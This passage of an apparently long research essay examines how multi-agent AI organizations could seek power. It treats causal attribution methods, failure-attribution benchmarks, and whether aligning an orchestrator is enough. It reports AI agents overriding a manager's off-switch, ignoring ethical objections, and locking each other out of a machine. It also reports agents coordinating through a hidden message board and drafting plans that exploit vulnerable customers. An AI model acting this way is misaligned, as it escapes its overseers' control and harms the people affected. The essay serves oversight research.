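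Agents can also know the goal without being allowed to do everything that would serve it. The US Army advises commanders to consider risk, trust, and legal and ethical ambiguity when they decide how closely to control subordinates, and the Australian Army Research Centre recommends training soldiers to switch between mission command and more centralized control. The hosting company could let its units reorganize their own work freely but require the owners' approval to buy servers, sign long contracts or restart a closed site. A unit might still conclude that the company needs more compute, but it couldn't direct the purchase unless it got around the approval rule or persuaded the owners.

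The owners could also share limits more widely than aims. A purchasing agent can insist that every contract allow cancellation at 90 days' notice without knowing that the owners want more customers. It should know that the owners want to be able to close the company, so that it doesn't trade the clause away for a discount. But if a supplier refuses the clause and the company will run out of servers without the contract, the agent can't judge how much the shortage matters. It would have to ask another agent or a person who knows the whole goal.

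## Finding which part of a multi-agent system is responsible

Engineers can rerun an AI organization from the same starting point with one part changed, whereas an army can't refight a battle with one officer missing. They could test the hosting company this way in a simulation. Language models seldom act identically each time, so the engineers would need many runs of each version. In every run, they would record two separate measures of the company's power gain: how many servers it added and how many months its owners would need to close it.

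### Four interventions

The simplest intervention is to remove the orchestrator after it has assigned the tasks. If the company keeps gaining servers, and finds a new supplier when the engineers block the old one, the orchestrator is no longer doing the means-end reasoning, though its earlier reasoning may survive in the units' instructions. If the gains stop, the orchestrator may have been planning, or the units may only have needed it to pass messages between them. Engineers can tell which by replacing the orchestrator with a program that only forwards messages.

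Engineers can also change the whole goal while leaving every subtask as it was. If the company's gains change, some part of it still uses the goal. If they don't, perhaps no part does, but the new goal might also call for the same gains. Spare compute helps with almost any objective, so a company that now has to maximize profit might buy the same servers for a different reason. The new goal should therefore be one that spare compute doesn't help with, such as closing the company in an orderly way within a year.

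Engineers can also hide the goal from chosen agents. If the gain falls when only the orchestrator loses access, its knowledge of the goal matters. If the gain stays the same even when no agent can read the goal, it may come from subgoals, procedures or feedback, or the agents may have guessed the goal from their instructions. To check for guessing, engineers can ask each agent afterwards to pick the real goal from a list. Hiding the orchestrator is a different experiment, because workers who don't know it exists could still know the organization's whole goal. According to *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), workers in most deployed systems don't know that an orchestrator exists.

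Finally, engineers can replace one agent with a weaker one and measure how much the company's gain drops. The size of the drop can mislead them, because a purchasing agent that can't fill in an order form would cut the gain to zero even if the original agent never chose what to buy. They learn more if the weaker agent handles routine orders as well as the original did but the company can no longer find a way around a ban, because the original agent was then probably searching for workarounds.

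### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Removing one part at a time can miss a cause when another part would have had the same effect. Suppose the legal unit's contracts and the reliability unit's backups would each delay a closure by the same 18 months. If engineers remove either unit, the delay doesn't change, so neither seems to matter.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation deals with such cases. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would have depended on the event under some change in the other circumstances that the definition allows. The delay would depend on the backups if there were no contracts, and on the contracts if there were no backups, so both are causes.

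Hana Chockler and Halpern made this a matter of degree in *Responsibility and blame*:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An event's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. The backups and the contracts each have a responsibility of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winners has a responsibility of 1. If the company has five backup sites and any one of them can restart the rest, each site's responsibility for keeping the company running is 1/5. An inspector who closed only one site at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

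The measure fits human judgment fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which groups counted triangles. The measure predicted how people assigned responsibility better than a simple test of whether the outcome would have changed if a member had acted differently.

But something can be responsible for an outcome without having a reason to bring it about. For example, a rival's bankruptcy can have a responsibility of 1 for the company's new customers. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is closer to what an inspector wants, because it averages an agent's responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before it acted. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, that one is fully responsible for the death, but if none of them knows who has it, each has a blame of 1/10. Even blame doesn't establish power-seeking, since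 the reliability unit might foresee that its backups will delay a closure but build them only to prevent outages.

### Dividing a gain into shares

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, as the six fully responsible voters show. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, do. To calculate them, engineers imagine the agents joining the organization one at a time, credit each agent with the increase when it joins, and average over every possible order:

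φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i) ]

Here v is the gain a set of agents achieves. Suppose the orchestrator alone gains 10 servers, the units alone gain 60, and together they gain 100. If the orchestrator joins first, it adds 10 and the units add 90. If the units join first, they add 60 and the orchestrator adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives the orchestrator a share of (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 servers and the units a share of (90 + 60) / 2 = 75.

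*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) calls this division fair because agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that makes no difference gets nothing, and the shares add up to the total. Shares can also be negative. For example, if the engineers measured how long a closure takes, a legal unit that insisted on a 90-day exit from every contract might have a negative share.

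The units' share of 75 servers doesn't show that no one reasoned from the whole goal. The units may have gained 60 without the orchestrator only because they still had the mandates it wrote for them. Suppose they gain just 5 when the engineers delete those mandates too. The orchestrator then adds 95 when it joins second, so its share rises to 52.5 and the units' share falls to 47.5. The shares change only because the engineers have changed what they count as removing the orchestrator. The ordinary calculation also counts an order in which the units start work before the agent that created them as heavily as the reverse order. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that structured cooperation seems to need measures that take the structure into account.

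A large share for the orchestrator wouldn't prove that it planned anything either. If the units can't work without messages from one another, an orchestrator that only forwards them will get a large share.

Engineers can find out how much the orchestrator's instructions matter by tracing the effect of a single decision. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for splitting such an effect into the part that passes through agents' later actions and the part that passes through the environment. In one simulated case, a clinician followed an AI assistant's advice and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overruled the assistant at one step, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The method attributes 45.6% of this effect to what the clinician and the assistant would have done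 next, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. It then uses Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the assistant.

In the hosting company, relaxing the orchestrator's limit on shortages from 0.1% to 1% would reduce the reserve by 760 servers. Nearly all of that effect would pass through the capacity unit's purchases, but it would start with the orchestrator, which bought no servers itself. Triantafyllou and colleagues also applied their method to a similar arrangement, in which a language model instructs two other agents. The method needs assumptions that can't be checked by observation, because several causal models may fit the same behavior but imply different outcomes had something been changed.

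Calculating Shapley values also takes a lot of computation. Five agents can form 32 different groups, counting the empty one, but 50 agents can form more than a quadrillion, so engineers would have to sample groups. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) notes that in tasks with many steps, the payoff from a contribution may come much later. A one-year simulation would miss most of the effect of a ten-year supply contract.

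### How well attribution works on AI systems

Researchers have tested a related skill: working out from the logs why a group of agents failed at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) presents 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and uses the earliest such mistake if there are several. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the responsible agents and steps, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When language models read the logs, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step 14.2%. Accuracy at finding the step fell almost to zero on the longest logs.

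*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) now appears to have the best overall result on these failures, identifying the agent in 72.3% of cases and the step in 52.7%. Its method maps how each step used earlier ones, then traces how errors spread. Newer models explain part of the improvement. With the same model, the three simple methods that Zhang and colleagues had tried identified the agent in at most 62.5% of cases and the step in at most 31.5%. But the map of how errors spread also helped, since accuracy in identifying the step fell to 40.2% when the model was given the same steps without it.

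Finding the step responsible for a failure remains hard in long logs. Deng and colleagues found the right step in only 17.2% of logs with 33 to 130 steps. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) did so in at most 23.6% of a different set of failures, which averaged 156 steps. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent 74.1% of the time but the right step only 32.8% of the time on the one carefully hand-built system in the original collection.

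Methods score much higher on artificial failures. For one large benchmark, researchers inserted an error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept those that then failed, so they knew the cause (*ReCast*, 2026). The method in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 90.9% of the benchmark's text-based runs, but in 27.1% of 218 natural failures. It still scored 86.8% on the artificial failures when the researchers masked the content words and left out the task descriptions, so it probably relied more on how the inserted steps looked than on what was wrong with them.

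An inspector of the hosting company would face a harder problem than any of these, because the methods look for a mistake and the company may have become hard to stop without one. Choosing the earliest decisive step would also tend to implicate the orchestrator, because it acts first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines several perspectives on the same failure instead of forcing a single answer. Most methods only estimate from the log what a correction would have done, but *Dittany* (2026) mentions an exception called DoVer, which makes the correction and runs the system again.

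Inspectors might do better with many logs than with one. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the failures of the hand-built system, all three of their methods identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. Inspectors might use similar methods to find which unit usually drives a company's gains, even if they can't reliably trace a particular purchase to the unit responsible.

### Testing for structure in the whole group

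Failure attribution assumes that one agent is responsible, but a group can behave in ways that no member's behavior predicts. Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin, and the company opens a new site only if the coins differ. An observer must see both coins to predict whether the site will open, because seeing only one leaves the odds even. Information theorists call this synergy, and they use information decomposition to separate it from information that only one part provides and information that the parts provide redundantly.

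In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they had to react differently from one another.

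Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One explained only the game, another also gave every agent a persona, and the last added an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the tests was

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of its members do. Riedl compared the results with data shuffled to break the links between agents.

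The pooled results showed synergy with all three prompts. The evidence from single groups was weak, since only about 3.5% of them passed a significance test that 5% would pass by chance. The current guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only with the last prompt, which suggests that groups given that prompt had settled into a stable pattern. Those groups didn't succeed significantly more often than the others. Across the experiment, the combination of synergy and redundancy predicted success, but neither did alone.

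Riedl acknowledges that the study used a single task, that short games make these quantities hard to estimate, and that some of the tests can detect synergy only between pairs. Synergy also occurs in very simple systems, so it doesn't imply sophisticated thought. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use such tests before claiming that a group is more than the sum of its parts. That standard is sensible, but the tests can't locate means-end reasoning. All of Riedl's agents knew the goal, and an orchestrator could produce the same statistical pattern by giving its units complementary instructions.

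### Varying who knows the goal

While servers are useful, a company whose orchestrator plans for the whole goal and one whose units follow well-chosen mandates will both gain them. The two should behave differently when servers become harmful without affecting any unit's subgoal, as when new racks cause outages but utilization stays on target. The most informative experiment would vary both whether servers cause this kind of harm and which agents know the goal. Every unit would have the same subtask and the same access to records of customers and outages. In some runs no agent would know the goal, in others only the orchestrator would, and in the rest every agent would. Within each of these sets, extra servers would help in half the runs and do harm in the other half.

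Suppose companies whose orchestrator knows the goal gain 100 servers when servers help and 20 when they do harm, while companies in which no agent knows the goal gain 90 and 85. Knowing the goal makes little difference when servers help, but when they do harm, the informed companies cut their gain by 80 servers and the others by only 5. This would support premise 3, that whatever connects the means to the goal represents the whole goal. If the uninformed companies cut their gain just as much, and their agents couldn't pick the goal from a list, that would be strong evidence against premise 3.

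Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came close in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, which compares AI organizations with single agents on 12 business tasks. They scored business results and ethics, not gains in power.

*SysAdmin* (2026) offers a possible measure of power-seeking by counting behaviors such as resource acquisition and self-preservation in frontier models. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of cases, and human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 flagged judgments they checked. If AI organizations sought power this rarely, engineers would need about 1,140 runs per condition, or nearly 7,000 for all six conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. They would probably need far fewer runs if they gave the company a task for which servers are plainly useful and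 measured how many it gained.

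## Whether aligning the orchestrator is enough

Testing a whole AI organization can take thousands of runs, so it would be convenient if developers could make one safe by working on a single agent. There is a hopeful argument that they can. Its premise is that an organization seeks power for its whole goal only if some part represents that goal and chooses power as a means to it. If only the orchestrator reasons from the goal, only the orchestrator could make that choice. Developers could then train and test the orchestrator until they were confident that it would never choose power, and leave the other agents as they are.

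Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for the orchestrator. The hosting company needs servers, and an orchestrator that buys them because they help keep customers is seeking power by the definition used so far. A more workable rule would let the orchestrator gain power only within limits the owners have approved, and forbid it from making the company harder for them to stop. Here, an orchestrator is *aligned* if it reliably follows this rule.

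Aligning the orchestrator would remove a serious danger. A planner that represents the whole goal can find plans that narrower searches miss, and a misaligned one could use that ability to prevent a shutdown. But the claim that nothing else needs fixing is much harder to defend.

### Power that the orchestrator never chose

The capacity unit bought servers to stay within its limit on shortages, and the reliability unit resisted a site's closure to protect its score. In both cases the orchestrator gave a sensible instruction, and the unit sought power to carry it out. An aligned orchestrator might have given the same instructions.

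A defender of the argument could require the orchestrator to foresee such results. This is often feasible for a single unit, since the orchestrator can ask, before settling on a score, what the unit would gain by resisting a closure. It is harder for combinations of units. The capacity and sales units each had a harmless target, but together they made the company grow without limit. Four units form 11 combinations of two or more, while 20 units form more than a million. Most of these combinations won't matter, but the orchestrator doesn't know in advance which ones will.

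The orchestrator could instead watch the units and correct them, but then it depends on what they report. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 kinds of group failure and found that agents with fixed roles tended to carry on with their tasks when conditions changed, without asking for clarification. Agents followed clear instructions and adapted well to very vague ones, but did worst with moderately ambiguous ones, where their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. A mandate that specifies the goal but not the means could easily be ambiguous in this way.

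The hopeful argument also depends on the units not reasoning from the whole goal. A language model can often guess from its instructions what a company is trying to do. Even a unit that doesn't guess the goal can plan skillfully for a narrow task, as the agents in Anthropic's migration experiment did when they locked one another out of a shared machine. An aligned orchestrator could have stepped in only if it had noticed in time and still had access to the machine.

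Some organizations have no orchestrator to align. The three agents that bought a data center against their own judgment had only a voting procedure, and the 45 agents that searched for security flaws chose their own work. For such groups, the argument naturally extends to aligning every agent, but this works only if agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

### Good agents in less ethical teams

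Shen and colleagues tested this by giving the same tasks to single agents and to organizations whose agents all ran on the same model. In 10 of the 12 tasks, an AI consultancy had to write a business proposal. Each of these tasks was based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized. In one, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans, and according to its records, poorer customers who refinanced and paid late fees brought in the most money. In the other two tasks, a software team had to build a news recommender and a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recommender could attract more views by spreading misinformation, and the hospital program could save money by missing sick patients.

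Language models graded the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, using the published principles on which Anthropic trains its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got very high marks, which explains part of the gap. When the researchers removed every refusal, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also judged the organizations' proposals less ethical.

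Given the bank's request, a single agent declined to target vulnerable customers and proposed a program to improve their finances. An organization given the same request planned to find customers through low-income zip codes, sell them loans designed for refinancing, and prepare documents to defend the plan against regulators.

Shen and colleagues trace the gap partly to the division of labor. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics. Some ignored emails from agents who objected, then stopped writing to them. In one software team, an agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of that team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

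The software team is some evidence against the idea that aligning the orchestrator is enough. Its project manager, which acted as the orchestrator, received both the business goal and the ethical one, and ran on the same model that behaved better alone. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, varying their hierarchy, roles and contacts, and found that these features had only small effects. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered more.

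The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. Of the five models studied, Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. The two GPT models showed little or no gap, but this is only partly reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send one another emails in the right format.

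The study measures ethics, not power-seeking, but limits on power may get lost in the same way when someone divides a task. If the owners' right to close the hosting company appears only in the orchestrator's instructions, a unit that negotiates supply contracts could easily ignore it.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, came closer to testing whether a responsible orchestrator is enough. It repeated the software tasks with one project manager and eight coding agents. In one version of the sepsis task, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, which was responsible for deciding what to do. This did not close the gap between teams and single agents. The team did much better when the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and let that coder change any file.

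The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group does less about a problem than they would alone. Agents in teams ran the finished program less often, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. A manager that waits for reports can't act on problems nobody has looked for. This manager also couldn't edit the program directly, so the result doesn't show what an orchestrator with more authority would have achieved.

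### When waiting for permission stops being worthwhile

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) comes closer to power-seeking, because its theoretical model concerns whether agents let people stop them. It extends a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the original game, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent is *corrigible* if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either acting at once or switching itself off.

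The agent doesn't know how valuable its action would be to the person. Its estimate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person usually makes the better choice but sometimes errs, and a number β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent is then corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if its estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it is confident enough to act without permission. It is more willing to wait if it is less certain or the person is more reliable.

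When there are several agents, each one's choice can depend on what it expects the others to do. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its alternatives. They consider only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.

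An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues illustrates how a group can fail. Two nations' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can respond at once or ask its government first. The first number in each cell is the first system's payoff:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
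| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is corrigible when alone. Both systems do best if both wait. But if each expects the other to act, each gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so both acting is also an equilibrium. The group therefore isn't corrigible, although each member is when alone.

These systems are rivals, while the units of an AI organization work toward a common objective. The general model is closer to an organization because every agent receives the same actual payoff, although the agents may disagree about what that payoff will be. In this model, if the combined value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible as a group of any size. If the values don't add up this way, an agent that would wait on its own may stop waiting once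 it expects another to act.

The published version replaces the two nations with two advertising agents in one firm. A manager can stop either agent's campaign, but each agent can override the manager and launch. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. If only one agent can launch, it will wait for the manager, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. It values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48.

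If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are their separate values. Suppose the second agent launches. By adding its own campaign, the first agent changes the payoff by

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

The first agent's estimate of this change has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so it will wait only if the mean is at most 0.32/2 = 0.16. It launches without permission because the manager might otherwise run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way, and in the only equilibrium both override the manager.

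The hosting company's units could face a similar choice if one budget has to cover both backups and new servers. An agent that overrides the owners because it expects a better result keeps its freedom from interference as a means to a goal, which fits the definition of power-seeking. An aligned orchestrator might prevent this by requiring both units to wait, so the example doesn't refute the hopeful argument for organizations that have an effective orchestrator.

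The game shows that this behavior is possible but doesn't measure how often real agents behave this way. Its agents choose at the same time, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and can override the person. In the version with common payoffs, the problem disappears if the person never errs, because waiting is then never worse than acting. Agrawal and colleagues note that communication or a hierarchy could make the failures more or less likely.

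### Following the majority

Agents can also influence one another simply by stating their opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. In groups of 50, they repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 and asked which opinion it supported. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

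P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(k(m + h))]

Here m runs from −1, when every agent supports the second opinion, to 1, when every agent supports the first. The number k measures how strongly the agents conform, and h measures their own preference for the first opinion.

For example, let k be 2 and h be 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. When everyone else supports the second, it chooses the first only 4% of the time. A large group that starts evenly split will settle on the first opinion. But if nearly everyone starts out supporting the second, support for it will stay at about 94%, even though the members would otherwise favor the first.

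De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck in this way on about 60% of the opinion pairs with a Gemini model and 30% with a ChatGPT model. Temporary members can also change a group permanently. When the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to one group of 50 and later removed them, the other agents kept the new opinion.

In this experiment, a group is "misaligned" if it supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even split, which need not be harmful. Some pairs of options were as trivial as pizza and pasta. The agents also had no memory, gave no reasons and couldn't discuss anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that share what they find while they work on a task. But it shows that a model's answer when it is alone can be a poor guide to its answer when it faces a majority.

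An aligned orchestrator would have little influence if its units treated it as one voice among 50, but they may treat it as a leader. When Huang and colleagues gave one agent a sign of authority, the others consistently followed that agent, even if that meant abandoning a plan that met the required standards. A good orchestrator could therefore steer a group away from a bad decision, but its units might be too deferential to correct its mistakes. Agents may also coordinate outside the structure their owners set up. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents did this through a hidden message board.

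### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to use better models, which can help, but developers can't count on it. The best evidence in its favor is Opus 4.5, which nearly closed the ethics gap in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models and found no clear improvement as the models became more capable. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught by Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, was 59 percentage points lower in a team than alone. For the older Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on the news task, so a small gap on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another.

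A second remedy is to carry the owners' limits into every subtask. Srinivasan and colleagues had the project manager write a document of safety requirements and send it to every coder. They also tried a group chat, and a safety lead with the authority to change any file. Averaged across the five models, these arrangements raised the share of sepsis cases caught as follows:

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points |
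|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The gain from the group chat could have been due to chance. The document made the coders more cautious but didn't lead them to test the finished program more often, while the safety lead did increase testing. The combination was also the most reliable arrangement on the news task, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. The drawback was that catching more cases meant treating more patients.

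For the hosting company, the document would set out the owners' right to close it, and a safety lead would check whether they could still close the whole company. But an agent that can change every unit's work itself has a lot of power. The owners could let the safety lead block purchases and undo changes, but not buy servers or sign contracts.

Written limits may not be enough when agents benefit from breaking them. Huang and colleagues found that agents often kept exploiting a situation after researchers warned them to behave fairly, as long as nothing in the environment enforced the warning. The owners could therefore enforce their limits with permissions, for example by making the purchasing software reject any contract without a 90-day exit. Agrawal and colleagues suggest making the effects of agents' actions closer to additive. Separate budgets might do this for units that would otherwise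 compete for money, though this idea comes from the model, not from an experiment.

A third remedy is to review mandates regularly. An outdated mandate does harm as long as it stays in force, so each one could expire after six months unless a reviewer confirms that it still serves the whole goal. The reviewer would check, for example, whether the reliability unit's score still includes a site that has no customers. There is only indirect evidence on how well this would work.

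Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, reports somewhat encouraging results from a system in which one agent drafts a document, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources. Over 474 tasks, the second agent classified about half of the drafts it checked as fabricated and sent them back for revision. But Waites acknowledges that these are observations of a working system with no comparison group. In the controlled experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, review by the manager, other coders or dedicated reviewers did not reliably close the gap. Prompting reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system did not reliably help either.

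Reviewers may do better when they have something definite to check, as Waites's second agent did. "Does this site still have customers?" is easier to answer reliably than "Is this mandate safe?" The reviewer should probably also run on a different model from the units, because agents on the same model may share its blind spots. Anderson similarly recommends models from different families for systems that monitor agents.

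Even with these remedies, the whole organization still needs to be tested, as Shen and colleagues also recommend. Anderson reports that the documents developers publish about new models contain hardly any tests of groups. For the hosting company, engineers could run the rerouting test in a simulation, then order a closure and time it. If the company failed, they might struggle to trace the failure to one unit, because current methods do this poorly in long logs, but they would know not to put the company into operation.

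Such tests need enough runs to catch rare failures. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. If the hosting company resisted closure in 2% of runs, a test of 30 runs would miss the problem 55% of the time, and a test of 150 runs about 5% of the time. Engineers would also have to repeat the test whenever they changed the model, since an upgrade that narrows the gap on one task can leave it unchanged on another.
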